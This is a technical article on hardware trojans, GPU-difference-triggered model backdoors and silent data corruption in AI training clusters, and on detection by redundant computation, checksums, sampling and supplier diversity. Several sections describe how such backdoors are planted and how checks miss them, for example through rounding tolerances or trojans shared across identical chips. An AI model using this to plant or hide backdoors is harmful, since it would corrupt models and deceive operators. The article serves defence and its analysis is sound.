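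The test was weaker when it used different types of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from both A100s and H200s as normal for the model Qwen3-30B, which widened the range of acceptable results and made a small change in the randomness setting hard to detect. The test worked well when it used only matching H200s. More varied hardware is less likely to share a flaw, but it can also make small errors harder to detect.

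Averages work best for detecting changes that affect many outputs, such as a provider secretly using a cheaper model. A trojan that alters one rare answer might barely change the average, although a checker that examined individual tokens could still notice a very large difference at one of them. Like electrical tests of finished chips, this method also needs trusted hardware to establish what is normal.

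### Hardware differences as a trigger

Differences between GPUs make results harder to check. Möller and colleagues, from the German research institutions BIFOLD, TU Berlin and CISPA, showed that attackers can also exploit these differences. Someone who supplies a model can alter it so that it gives the right answer for a chosen input on one type of GPU and a wrong answer on another. The attack doesn't require a trojan in the GPUs or a special pattern in the input.

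The attacker first adjusts the model until the chosen input lies almost exactly on the boundary between two answers. The attacker then makes further small changes so that rounding differences cause the two GPUs to give different answers.

Möller and colleagues tested three image-recognition models on an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 in a mode that divides one GPU into several virtual ones. For each pair of setups, they made 100 attempts with different target images. With FP32, the attack worked at least 94% of the time on average, except on one model where the two A100 setups gave bit-identical results and it never worked. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to expose them.

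The attacker can also make a single chosen GPU type give the wrong answer while all the others give the right one. This worked between 64% and 99% of the time, depending on the GPU and the model. Putting several triggers in one model was harder, and the attack became ineffective with more than four target images.

| Defense | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Adding slight noise to the input | Most with moderate noise, few with more |
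| Changing how many inputs the GPU processes together | From almost none to almost all, depending on the setup |
| Running an FP32 model partly in lower precision | About 10% to 25% |
| One more training step on clean data | 0% to 6%, depending on the model |

Möller and colleagues recommend further training as a defense against the attack, which suggests that it threatens finished models more than models still in training, whose weights change at every step. Forcing GPUs to produce identical results should also stop the attack, since no difference would be left to trigger it, but only if the method covers every operation in the model.

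Comparing two types of GPU would expose the attack if the chosen input was run and the checker compared the final answers. A check that only tested whether the numbers were within tolerance could miss it, because the numbers differ by no more than normal rounding. With three types of GPU, a majority vote would also correct the error if the attack targeted only one of them. But an operator might then blame the outvoted GPU, although the fault is in the model. An attacker could use this to get healthy chips removed from service.

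An attacker can sometimes cause disagreements without altering the model. BIFOLD describes related research in which the same model could classify a specially made image as a cat when running on Intel's math library and as a dog when running on Nvidia's. A system that compares chips from different companies therefore has to expect some disagreements that an outsider caused deliberately.

### A trojan that waits for its target

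An accelerator's makers usually don't know which models it will run, which makes it hard to plant a trojan that changes one model's answers in a useful way. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024), in *Evil from Within*, got around this with a trojan that someone programs after the chip is in use. The attack has four stages:

1. Someone adds the trojan during design or manufacture. It does nothing yet.
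2. After a customer installs the chip, the attacker gets a copy of the customer's model and works out which few parameters to change.
3. The attacker loads the new values into the trojan.
4. Whenever the chip runs that model, the trojan replaces the original values with the new ones as they enter the chip.

Warnecke and colleagues built the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and used it to attack a model that recognizes traffic signs. Changing 30 parameters made the model mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign 78.15% of the time when the image contained a certain pattern. They report that those 30 are 0.069% of the parameters, but that percentage fits the size of the network's last layer, not the whole network. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the original model on that chip. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and didn't slow it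 down. The model's files never changed, so checking them wouldn't reveal the attack.

A second chip could expose this trojan. Warnecke and colleagues say that a customer can find it by comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same compressed model running in software, although this wouldn't reveal the pattern that triggers it. The trojan uses its altered parameters for every image, so the model's raw scores should often be slightly wrong even when the final answer is right. Comparing those scores exactly could expose the trojan on ordinary images, while comparing only final answers might not expose it until an image contains the pattern. Exact comparison is realistic here because this accelerator uses 8-bit fixed-point numbers, which behave like integers.

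Comparing results with an identical second chip is enough if the attacker has programmed only one of the two. If the attacker has programmed both, a chip of a different design helps, unless the comparison then needs a tolerance wide enough to hide the small errors in the scores.

Comparison is less useful against a later attack called HAMLOCK, which splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the attacker alters at most three of the model's neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a trigger appears. A trojan in the chip detects those values and changes the model's output. On a clean chip, the altered model gives the right answer even for images that contain the trigger, so comparing a clean chip with the compromised one would expose the attack when such an image came up.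 On other images, both chips could give the same scores, and then even an exact comparison would not reveal the attack.

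## The cost of repeating computation in a training cluster

An airliner can carry nine lanes of flight computing because the computers are a tiny part of its cost. Suppose each of the 777's three flight computers cost $500,000 and the airplane cost $150 million. The computers would make up 1% of the price, and leaving out two of them would save about 0.7%. In an AI training cluster, the accelerators are the main expense, so to run every calculation twice, an operator has to buy the most expensive part again.

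In 2024 the AI company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). The GPUs were Nvidia H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each. The table assumes a price of $30,000 per GPU and leaves out servers, networking and cooling, which would also have to grow.

| Each calculation runs | GPUs needed | Cost of GPUs | Power for GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
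| Once | 100,000 | $3 billion | 70 megawatts |
| Twice | 200,000 | $6 billion | 140 megawatts |
| Three times | 300,000 | $9 billion | 210 megawatts |

An operator who can't get more chips has to repeat the computation on the same ones, which takes longer. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. Doing all the work twice on those chips would have taken 108 days, and doing it three times would have taken 162. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the computing cost of the largest training runs at close to $1 billion, so repeating one in full would cost about that much again.

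Few developers would accept this cost. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding monitoring processors to accelerators. They roughly guess that the extra cost would become a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the processors, and 20% with high-level support.

Training can tolerate longer delays than flight control. An airplane needs the right elevator command within a fraction of a second, so it carries a third computer to settle disagreements. The operator of a cluster can stop, go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and repeat the disputed work on other chips. Running a calculation twice is therefore enough at first, and the second run can happen hours later.

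### What operators do about faulty chips

Operators already look for accelerators that by accident produce wrong results without any error signal, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have an incident about every five days, and one of 100,000 GPUs about every 19 hours. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

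Other companies' figures are similar. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of a silent corruption incident every one to two weeks in Google's clusters. It also says that Meta attributed about 1.4% of the hardware failures in its 16,000-GPU training runs to silent corruption.

Even a defective chip computes correctly most of the time, so a short test can easily miss it. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking on accelerators already known to be defective, or about one every 1,100 hours. Meta (2025) runs directed tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. At ByteDance, eight faulty machines had passed earlier screening, and the chip vendor's diagnostics took hours and found only two of them.

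Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs to find out why standard tests missed more than 60% of such devices. Some failed only on particular operations, or only when the numbers fell within a certain range. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared about a year afterward. Temperature sensors and memory error counts showed nothing unusual.

ByteDance therefore looks for faulty GPUs by repeating the work that went wrong. Its SDCHunter system works as follows:

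1. Engineers notice a symptom, such as a crash or a sudden jump in the loss, the number that measures the model's errors.
2. The system returns to the last checkpoint, divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data.
3. It compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. Healthy halves match bit for bit, because ByteDance fixes the order of every calculation.
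4. It removes the group of GPUs whose results differ, and training resumes within an hour.
5. It repeats the faulty step on that group and on a healthy one, and traces the first wrong number to a single GPU.

The system had caught 40 defective GPUs by mid-2026, with an overhead below 4%.

Lei and colleagues' system, AEGIS, checks computations without waiting for a symptom. Training programs often calculate intermediate results twice because recalculating them takes less memory than storing them. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two results, which adds very little overhead because the program already repeats the work. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents.

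### Why these checks can miss a trojan

A trojan that waits for a trigger passes a scheduled test as long as the test doesn't contain the trigger. Replaying real training data is better, because a trigger hidden in the data will occur again. But if the trojan is in the chip's design, both halves of the cluster have it and produce the same wrong result. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparison can't settle such a case, but they consider it unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and independent of one another. That is true of worn-out chips but not of chips made from a corrupted design. SDCHunter would fall back on machines known to be good and on the vendor's diagnostics, but every machine with the same kind of GPU would have the trojan, and the diagnostics may not contain the trigger.

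AEGIS has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The accidental faults it found were erratic, so a faulty GPU that repeated a calculation often produced a different result. A trojan triggered by the data would make the same error both times, so the fingerprints would match.

These systems would work better against a trojan in only a few chips, because the operator would remove the chips that disagreed with the rest. But the operator might never learn that anyone had tampered with them, because engineers have little reason to suspect sabotage in a cluster where an accidental fault turns up every 19 hours.

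### Rechecking a random share

A different kind of chip can expose a trojan that identical chips share, and it doesn't have to repeat everything. Call the work that one accelerator does in one training step a work unit. Suppose the operator rechecks each unit with probability s. If an attacker corrupts k units, all of them escape with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is:

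P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Corrupted units | Rechecking 0.1% | Rechecking 1% | Rechecking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Rechecking 1% of the work on a 16,384-GPU cluster takes about 164 more accelerators of the same speed. This will probably catch an attacker who must corrupt hundreds of units of work, but it will miss a single corrupted unit 99% of the time.

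The formula assumes that a recheck always exposes a corrupted unit. If the tolerance for rounding differences hides half of the errors, it halves the effective value of s. Rechecking 1% of units then catches an attacker with 300 corrupted units 78% of the time instead of 95%.

The attacker also must not know which units the operator will recheck. If this information reaches the accelerator before it finishes its work, a trojan can behave correctly on those units. The operator should therefore record the results before choosing the sample.

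### How many corrupted steps an attack needs

Training tolerates small errors, so slowly making a model worse takes many corrupted steps. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%. The loss differed by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. But a normal loss doesn't prove that the model is unharmed. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of that work, faults can make a model's weights drift badly while its loss looks unaffected.

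One corrupted accelerator can wreck a run. If it outputs "not a number", the code for an undefined result, every sum that includes that output also becomes undefined. The error can spread through the whole model in one step, but it is easy to notice. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that repeating the latest step after an alarm could effectively limit the damage. An attacker who wanted to keep a run from finishing would have to strike repeatedly, giving the operator more chances to find the cause.

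*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* reports that the harm from faulty hardware depends strongly on how stable the training is. An attacker could wait to corrupt a step until training is unstable, when the error would do the most damage.

Backdoors are harder to classify. If a trojan can only nudge training updates, it probably needs many steps, because each update is small and later ones can undo it. If it can overwrite weights directly, one step may be enough. The trojan in the Xilinx accelerator design had to change only 30 parameters to make a model misread stop signs, and an attacker could make such a change just before the operator saved the finished model. Experiments on faulty chips can't show how few steps a backdoor needs, because accidental errors aren't chosen to create one.

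Operators could recheck all the work at the points where a single corruption does the most harm. Repeating the last 1,000 steps of a 500,000-step run in full, for example, adds only 0.2% to the work. The attacker could still corrupt an earlier step, but later training might undo the change.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in training multiplies matrices, and checking a product takes far less work than calculating it. Suppose an accelerator multiplies matrices A and B and returns C. The simplest check adds up each row of C. If C is right, the result equals A multiplied by the row sums of B:

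C × 1 = A × (B × 1)

Here 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion steps, and the check takes about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer.

Errors that cancel within a row escape this check. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds solved the problem in the 1970s by replacing the ones with a random column of zeros and ones. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A trojan adds 1 to the first number in the first row and subtracts 1 from the second, so the row becomes (20, 21).

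| Test column | A × (B × column) | Corrupted C × column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (20, 43) | Caught |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | Caught |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |

A random column catches this error half the time. Freivalds proved that a random column has at least a one-half chance of catching any wrong product, even if an attacker chooses the errors, as long as the attacker doesn't know the column in advance. With 20 random columns, the chance of missing a wrong product is below one in a million. For the 4,096-row matrices, those 20 tests take about 1.5% as much arithmetic as the multiplication.

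This guarantee requires exact arithmetic, but on AI accelerators the checker has to allow for rounding. AEGIS uses the column of ones and adds up the results inside the GPU before the final rounding, because rounding to 16 bits can hide real errors. In tests, checks on the rounded results worked as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. These checksums, together with AEGIS's comparisons of repeated work, slowed training by 1.6% to 2.4% on average. ByteDance reduced this to 0.86% in production by applying the checksums to only some of the products.

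When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the suspicious part of the calculation and confirms a fault only if the new answer differs from the old one. This avoids false alarms from rounding, but it would also miss a trojan that makes the same error every time. AEGIS gives a separate warning when a checksum differs greatly from those of other GPUs.

The same GPU does the multiplication and calculates the checksum, so a trojan could falsify both. A trusted chip could do the check, but it would need a copy of the matrices. At an H100's top speed, the 4,096-row multiplication takes about 0.14 milliseconds. Sending the two inputs and the result to another chip in that time requires more than 700 gigabytes a second. Petrie and Aarne give the bandwidth between an H100 and the wider network as 128 gigabytes a second, enough for about one product in six. A trusted checker outside the accelerator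 would therefore also have to check only a sample of the products.

Matrix checks also don't verify that the inputs were right. The Xilinx trojan swapped parameters as they entered the chip, and the chip then multiplied the false values correctly. The checks don't cover the rest of the training program either. ByteDance found one additional faulty GPU by other means, and its error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't protect.

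### Duplicating only the vulnerable parts

Chip designers can save money by repeating only the calculations where an error does the most harm. Sun, Halak and Kazmierski at the University of Southampton designed accelerators for three small networks that recognize traffic signs (*Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*). They put a trojan in one type of circuit at a time and measured how often the network then misread a sign. Without a trojan, the networks misread 4% to 9% of signs.

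| Circuit with the trojan | Signs misread |
|---|---|
| Final unit, which picks the highest-scoring answer | 100% |
| Units that limit values to between 0 and 6 | 68% to 91% |
| Units that pick the largest of several values | 8% to 35% |
| Multipliers in the main layers | 4% to 14% |

Making three copies of the most vulnerable units and voting on their outputs added 6% to 10% to the chip's area, compared with 99% for protecting every unit. With a trojan in the worst remaining place, the networks misread 9% to 14% of signs. Using a few spare units to check the vulnerable ones in turn adds only 0.2% to 0.4% to the area. A trojan can cause errors until its unit is checked, but checking all the vulnerable units takes at most 148 clock cycles.

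The savings depend on the generous assumptions that the attacker can alter only one unit and can't change the design file behind all three copies. The multipliers also looked safe partly because their trojan only made them less precise. A trojan that output arbitrary numbers could do much more harm. The method doesn't protect against leaks, and only a chip's designer can use it.

*TrainSDC* (2026) describes a similar approach in software, which recomputes part of the attention calculation and checks that certain other values stay within a normal range. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps. In tests on two small language models, it caught 63% and 71% of injected faults. It caught about 80% of faults that changed 100,000 numbers but only about 42% of those that changed ten, and an attacker would try to change as few numbers as possible.

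### Rechecking samples on several kinds of machine

Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a working draft, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines random rechecking with dissimilar machines. The aim is to let rival governments verify an agreement on AI when neither trusts the other's chips:

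1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of servers. They send the inspecting government only hashes of the data.
2. The operator keeps the data, along with the details needed to repeat the arithmetic exactly, such as the type of chip and the software version.
3. The inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers in its own building.
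4. At least three machines with different hardware, software and suppliers recompute the work. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and an outside party trusts the last.
5. The machines compare their conclusions and release a result only if they agree. A disagreement starts an investigation.

An AI company worried about trojans in its own accelerators could use a simpler version, because it wouldn't have to hide its data from itself.

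In SANNA, trusted cores repeat the whole calculation. Cankaya would let each party's trusted chip pass the heavy computation to a fast, untrusted accelerator. The trusted chip sends the accelerator the inputs but not the answer its output should match, so a compromised accelerator can't copy it. This doesn't help if the accelerator has the same trojan as the original chip, but Cankaya wants the machines' parts to come from independent sources.

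Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the three machines were as efficient as the original accelerators, spending 1% on them would pay for rechecking a third of 1% of the work. An attacker who corrupted 300 units of work would then be caught 63% of the time.

The draft's own figures look better because they limit the share of work that could be bad, not the number of bad units. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the work is bad, however large the cluster. This is useful for finding a government that secretly runs forbidden work on a large scale. But a run of 500,000 steps on 16,384 accelerators has about 8 billion work units, and 0.1% of them is 8 million, far more than a trojan might need.

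Cankaya argues that a modest chance of detection can still deter a cheater who has to stay hidden, because one detection exposes the cheating. The same should apply to an intelligence agency that has planted a trojan. However, a mismatch doesn't show whether an attack, a stray bit flip or a software bug caused it, and attackers may count on investigators blaming an accident. The draft calls for testing to learn what ordinary errors look like, and leaves the details of an investigation open.

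The design also needs guards, inspections and shielding to stop anyone from bypassing the taps. Cankaya describes the software that repeats a GPU's exact arithmetic on other hardware as an unoptimized proof of concept. Training is harder to monitor than running a finished model because its accelerators exchange so much data. The operator can put the taps around the whole cluster, but they would then record only what goes in and out, not what each accelerator did. The operator could instead tap the networks inside the cluster, but these carry so much traffic that the taps would probably have to sample it.

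## Shared suppliers, leaked secrets and remote shutdown

The checking machines in Cankaya's design need parts from independent sources, as does any cluster that relies on several brands of accelerator to expose a trojan in one of them. Accelerator designers compete with one another, but most use the same foundry. Even fully independent chips would protect only the results of a calculation. They wouldn't stop one chip from leaking a model's weights, and they would help against a shutdown only if the remaining chips could take over the work.

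### Where competing brands meet

The table lists five accelerators in use in 2026. Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and SMIC is its largest Chinese competitor. The memory column covers high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor in the same package.

| Accelerator | Designer | Foundry | Packaging | Memory | Design tools |
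|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | Probably Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens |
| AMD MI350 | AMD | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | Samsung, Micron | Probably the same three |
| Google Ironwood | Google, with Broadcom | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | Not published | Probably the same three |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Amazon's Annapurna Labs | TSMC | Mainly TSMC | Not published | Probably the same three |
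| Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei's HiSilicon | SMIC and TSMC | Chinese companies | Samsung, SK Hynix | Not published |

Designers don't publish full lists of their suppliers, so the entries for design tools are inferred from the market, which Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate outside China. Google and Amazon don't name their memory makers, but only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell this kind of memory in quantity outside China.

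Even the Chinese design shares suppliers with the American ones. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, examined Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2025 and found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the two South Korean makers. Huawei has since announced its own memory, so its newer chips may share fewer suppliers with American accelerators.

An operator who bought from Nvidia, AMD and Google would therefore have three designs made by one foundry, TSMC. An attacker inside TSMC would have to alter each chip's layout differently and give all three alterations the same trigger. That is harder than altering one design, but the attacker would have to get into only one company.

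Memory is a less obvious point where supply chains meet. All the weights an accelerator uses pass through its memory, and each memory stack includes a die with logic circuits that could hold a trojan. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, note that some security analyses treat memory inside the package as trusted because an outsider can't easily tap the wires between it and the processor. That assumption is reasonable against an attacker with a probe, but it doesn't cover a memory maker that has altered the stack.

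Different accelerators may also share a host processor. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker with full control of the host could read the data it sends to an accelerator without attacking the accelerator.

### What a second foundry would separate

Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips. Each would use its own staff, machines and masks, so an insider at TSMC couldn't alter the chips they made. A second TSMC plant would provide less separation, because the company's engineers use similar processes and share files across sites.

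Using a second foundry doesn't make the steps before fabrication independent. Elon Musk said in 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would both make Tesla's AI5 chip, in slightly different versions because the two companies turn a design into physical form differently. A trojan in the circuit description would end up in both versions, and one introduced by a design tool or a licensed circuit block could too. Both versions might also go to the same packaging plant or use the same memory.

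However, making one design at two foundries allows a more exact comparison than buying two brands. Both versions have the same logic, so with the same software and settings their results should match bit for bit. An operator could compare them without allowing a tolerance in which a trojan could hide small errors. This would expose an alteration by one foundry but not a trojan in the shared design, whereas a comparison between brands can also expose a trojan in one company's design.

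### Better results, weaker secrecy

Suppose an operator runs each calculation on chips from three vendors and votes on the results. Assume that an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each vendor's chips, independently of the others. The 5% is invented, since nobody has measured this risk. The chance that the attacker controls at least two of the three, and so the vote, is:

3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.7%

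The chance that the attacker controls at least one is:

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

With a single vendor, there would be a 5% risk that the chip is corrupted, and it could then both give a wrong result and leak the model. Voting across vendors cuts the risk of a wrong result to about a seventh of that, but it nearly triples the risk that the model runs on at least one corrupted chip, which is enough to leak it.

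Now suppose all three vendors use one foundry, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker there alters all their chips. The attacker's chance of controlling the vote can't fall below 5%, however careful the vendors are. If each vendor's own 5% risk remains as well, it is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7% = 5.7%

The table gives the results for other arrangements, with a separate 5% risk at each vendor and each foundry.

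| Arrangement | Attacker controls the result | Attacker controls at least one chip type |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor, one foundry | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Three vendors, one foundry | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| Three vendors, two of them sharing a foundry | 6.1% | 22.6% |
| Three vendors, three foundries | 2.7% | 26.5% |

Moving one of the three vendors to a second foundry doesn't protect the vote. The first foundry still makes two of the three chips, so an attacker there controls the majority, and the second foundry adds its own risk.

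A second foundry helps much more when an operator only compares two chips and repeats the work elsewhere if they disagree, which is usually enough for training. An attacker then has to control both chips to get a wrong result through. The chance of that is about 5.2% if the chips' two vendors share a foundry and just under 1% if they don't.

These figures still assume that the vendors' own risks are independent. As with separately written programs, a common cause can make joint failures more likely. For example, an intelligence agency that can get into one chip company has probably tried to get into the others.

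### Leaks that voting can't see

A voter compares outputs, so it can't detect a chip that calculates every number correctly but also sends the weights to an attacker. Lee and colleagues divide the security of AI hardware into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and describe trojans that attack each. Voting mainly protects integrity, the correctness of the results.

Lee and colleagues also explain why accelerators are hard to spy on from outside. Power measurements show the combined effect of many simultaneous calculations, and a model contains far more data than an encryption key. A trojan inside the chip can get around the first difficulty by transmitting selected data through changes in power use, in a pattern that its owner can read.

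A large model's size makes it harder to leak, even for a trojan. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long it would take to send the model or a 256-bit encryption key at three speeds.

| Speed of the leak | Encryption key | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 500,000 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Under a millisecond | About 6 months |
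| 100 billion bits per second | Almost no time | Under 3 minutes |

An accelerator's normal network connection can reach the fastest speed, while a hidden signal in its power consumption would be much slower. Operators can therefore make a model much harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the cluster. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data to protect its weights. An attacker can leak the model faster by compressing it or taking only part of it, so the limit has to be strict.

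Such limits don't protect keys. If an attacker has already copied an encrypted file of weights, leaking the key at one bit per second for four minutes is enough to unlock it. Keys are safer outside the accelerator, in separate devices such as the one that splits each key among several smart-card chips.

Operators can also limit where each chip can send data. Petrie and Aarne propose placing a separate processor in the accelerator's data path to check the traffic without trusting the accelerator. They designed it to verify that AI developers follow agreed rules, but a processor in that position could also block messages to unapproved destinations. One way to build it is to modify the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to the wider network. They think companies other than the accelerator's maker might be able to do this. Building it into the accelerators themselves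 would take longer, and they estimate that such accelerators would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones from the most advanced AI development.

The added processor is a trusted checker that would have access to a lot of confidential data. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open source so that outsiders can look for backdoors. The processor can't stop a trojan from signaling through power use or the timing of permitted messages. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that read power measurements remotely through a chip's monitoring software, so an operator should restrict access to those measurements too.

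Limiting what each chip can access is harder to combine with voting. Suppose an operator divides a model into 16 parts and gives each part to a separate group of accelerators. A trojan in one group's chips could then leak only a sixteenth of the weights. But a second vendor's chips can't recheck a calculation without the same weights and data, so if they recheck random samples from the whole model, they will eventually receive all of it. Restricting them to one part prevents them from leaking the other 15 but leaves those 15 unchecked.

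Exact comparison does close one leak. If the operator accepts results that match within a tolerance, a trojan can hide stolen data in the last digits of otherwise normal numbers, and anyone who later obtains those numbers can read it. If every digit has to match another chip's, hiding data this way causes a mismatch.

### If one vendor's chips stop

An airplane survives the loss of some computers because others keep running, and the 777 has a simpler direct mode in case they all stop. Part of a training run's hardware can also keep running if some of its chips come from a second vendor. A training run has no equivalent of direct mode, because no simpler machine could do the work in a reasonable time, but unlike an airplane, it can stop safely.

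Stopping is more dangerous where people depend on a chip's output from moment to moment. NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems among the equipment that uses its GPUs.

Suppose a cluster like the one that trained Llama 3 has half of its 16,384 accelerators from vendor A and half from vendor B, all equally fast. Halfway through a run planned to take 54 days, every chip from vendor A stops. The chips from vendor B stop too, because each step needs results from the whole cluster. The operator loads the last checkpoint onto vendor B's chips. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, the run loses half an hour of work on average. The remaining 27 days of training take 54 days at half speed. If vendor B had supplied only a tenth of the chips, the remaining training would take 270 days.

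Memory probably wouldn't prevent the restart. Training often needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weights and the running averages used to update them, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights. If each of the 8,192 remaining accelerators has 192 gigabytes of memory, together they have nearly 100 times that much. Intermediate results also take up memory, but the operator can reduce the amount by processing fewer examples at once.

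Software is the bigger obstacle. Vendor B's chips need their own kernels, may use different low-precision number formats, and may work best with the model divided differently. Both vendors' software must also be able to load the checkpoint. Operators are used to restarting after small failures. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during one 54-day period of Llama 3's training, about one every three hours. But replacing a few chips with identical ones doesn't show whether a run can move to another vendor's hardware, so an operator would have to rehearse that move before it was needed.

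Using two vendors also makes an interruption more likely. If each vendor's chips have an independent 5% chance of stopping during a run, a run that uses both has a 9.8% chance of being interrupted. The chance that both stop and leave nothing to restart on is 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single vendor. The operator could avoid the extra interruptions by training on one vendor's chips and using the other's for work that can wait. If both vendors used the same foundry, the protection against losing both sets of chips would be weaker, as it is for voting.

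Petrie and Aarne explain that many chips run only firmware, their built-in low-level software, that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer could therefore disable them with an update, without needing a trojan. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a few chips first and waiting to see whether they fail, but this won't catch firmware set to disable chips after the waiting period.

Some chips also block firmware with a version number below a stored minimum. This stops an attacker from reinstalling a version with known flaws, but it could also stop an operator from undoing a bad update. When Airbus found a problem with an A320 software release, airlines could return to the previous one.

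Petrie and Aarne also propose enforcing rules on AI development with firmware that would stop the accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its permission to run. Anyone who could block the renewals could shut the chips down, but someone who stole the signing key couldn't do so just by issuing permissions. A second vendor would help only if its chips didn't depend on the same authority.

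### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Fear of remote shutdown became a trade dispute in 2025. Nvidia designed its H20 accelerator for sale in China under US export limits. In July, after the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling it there, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement of July 31. The statement gave two main grounds for summoning Nvidia. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were mature. Both points could be true without the H20 containing either feature. The regulator offered no technical evidence, such as an image of a suspicious circuit or a record of unexplained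 network traffic.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In its later blog post, the company argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because it would be a single point of failure. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The company accepted remote features in software that the user controls.

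This is a good argument against building a kill switch, and Nvidia would lose a lot of business if anyone found one. But buyers can't verify the denial, because they don't have Nvidia's layout to check the chip against. Nvidia also can't be certain that nobody altered the chip during manufacture or packaging.

The suspicion seems to have affected purchases anyway. On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

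Chinese companies had reason to be cautious even if they believed Nvidia that its H20 chips had no backdoor. According to Geopolitechs, the regulator opened a security review of the American memory maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and ruled against it on May 21. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products. A company that installed H20s risked having to replace them after a similar ruling.

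Support for tracking grew in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill against chip smuggling in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

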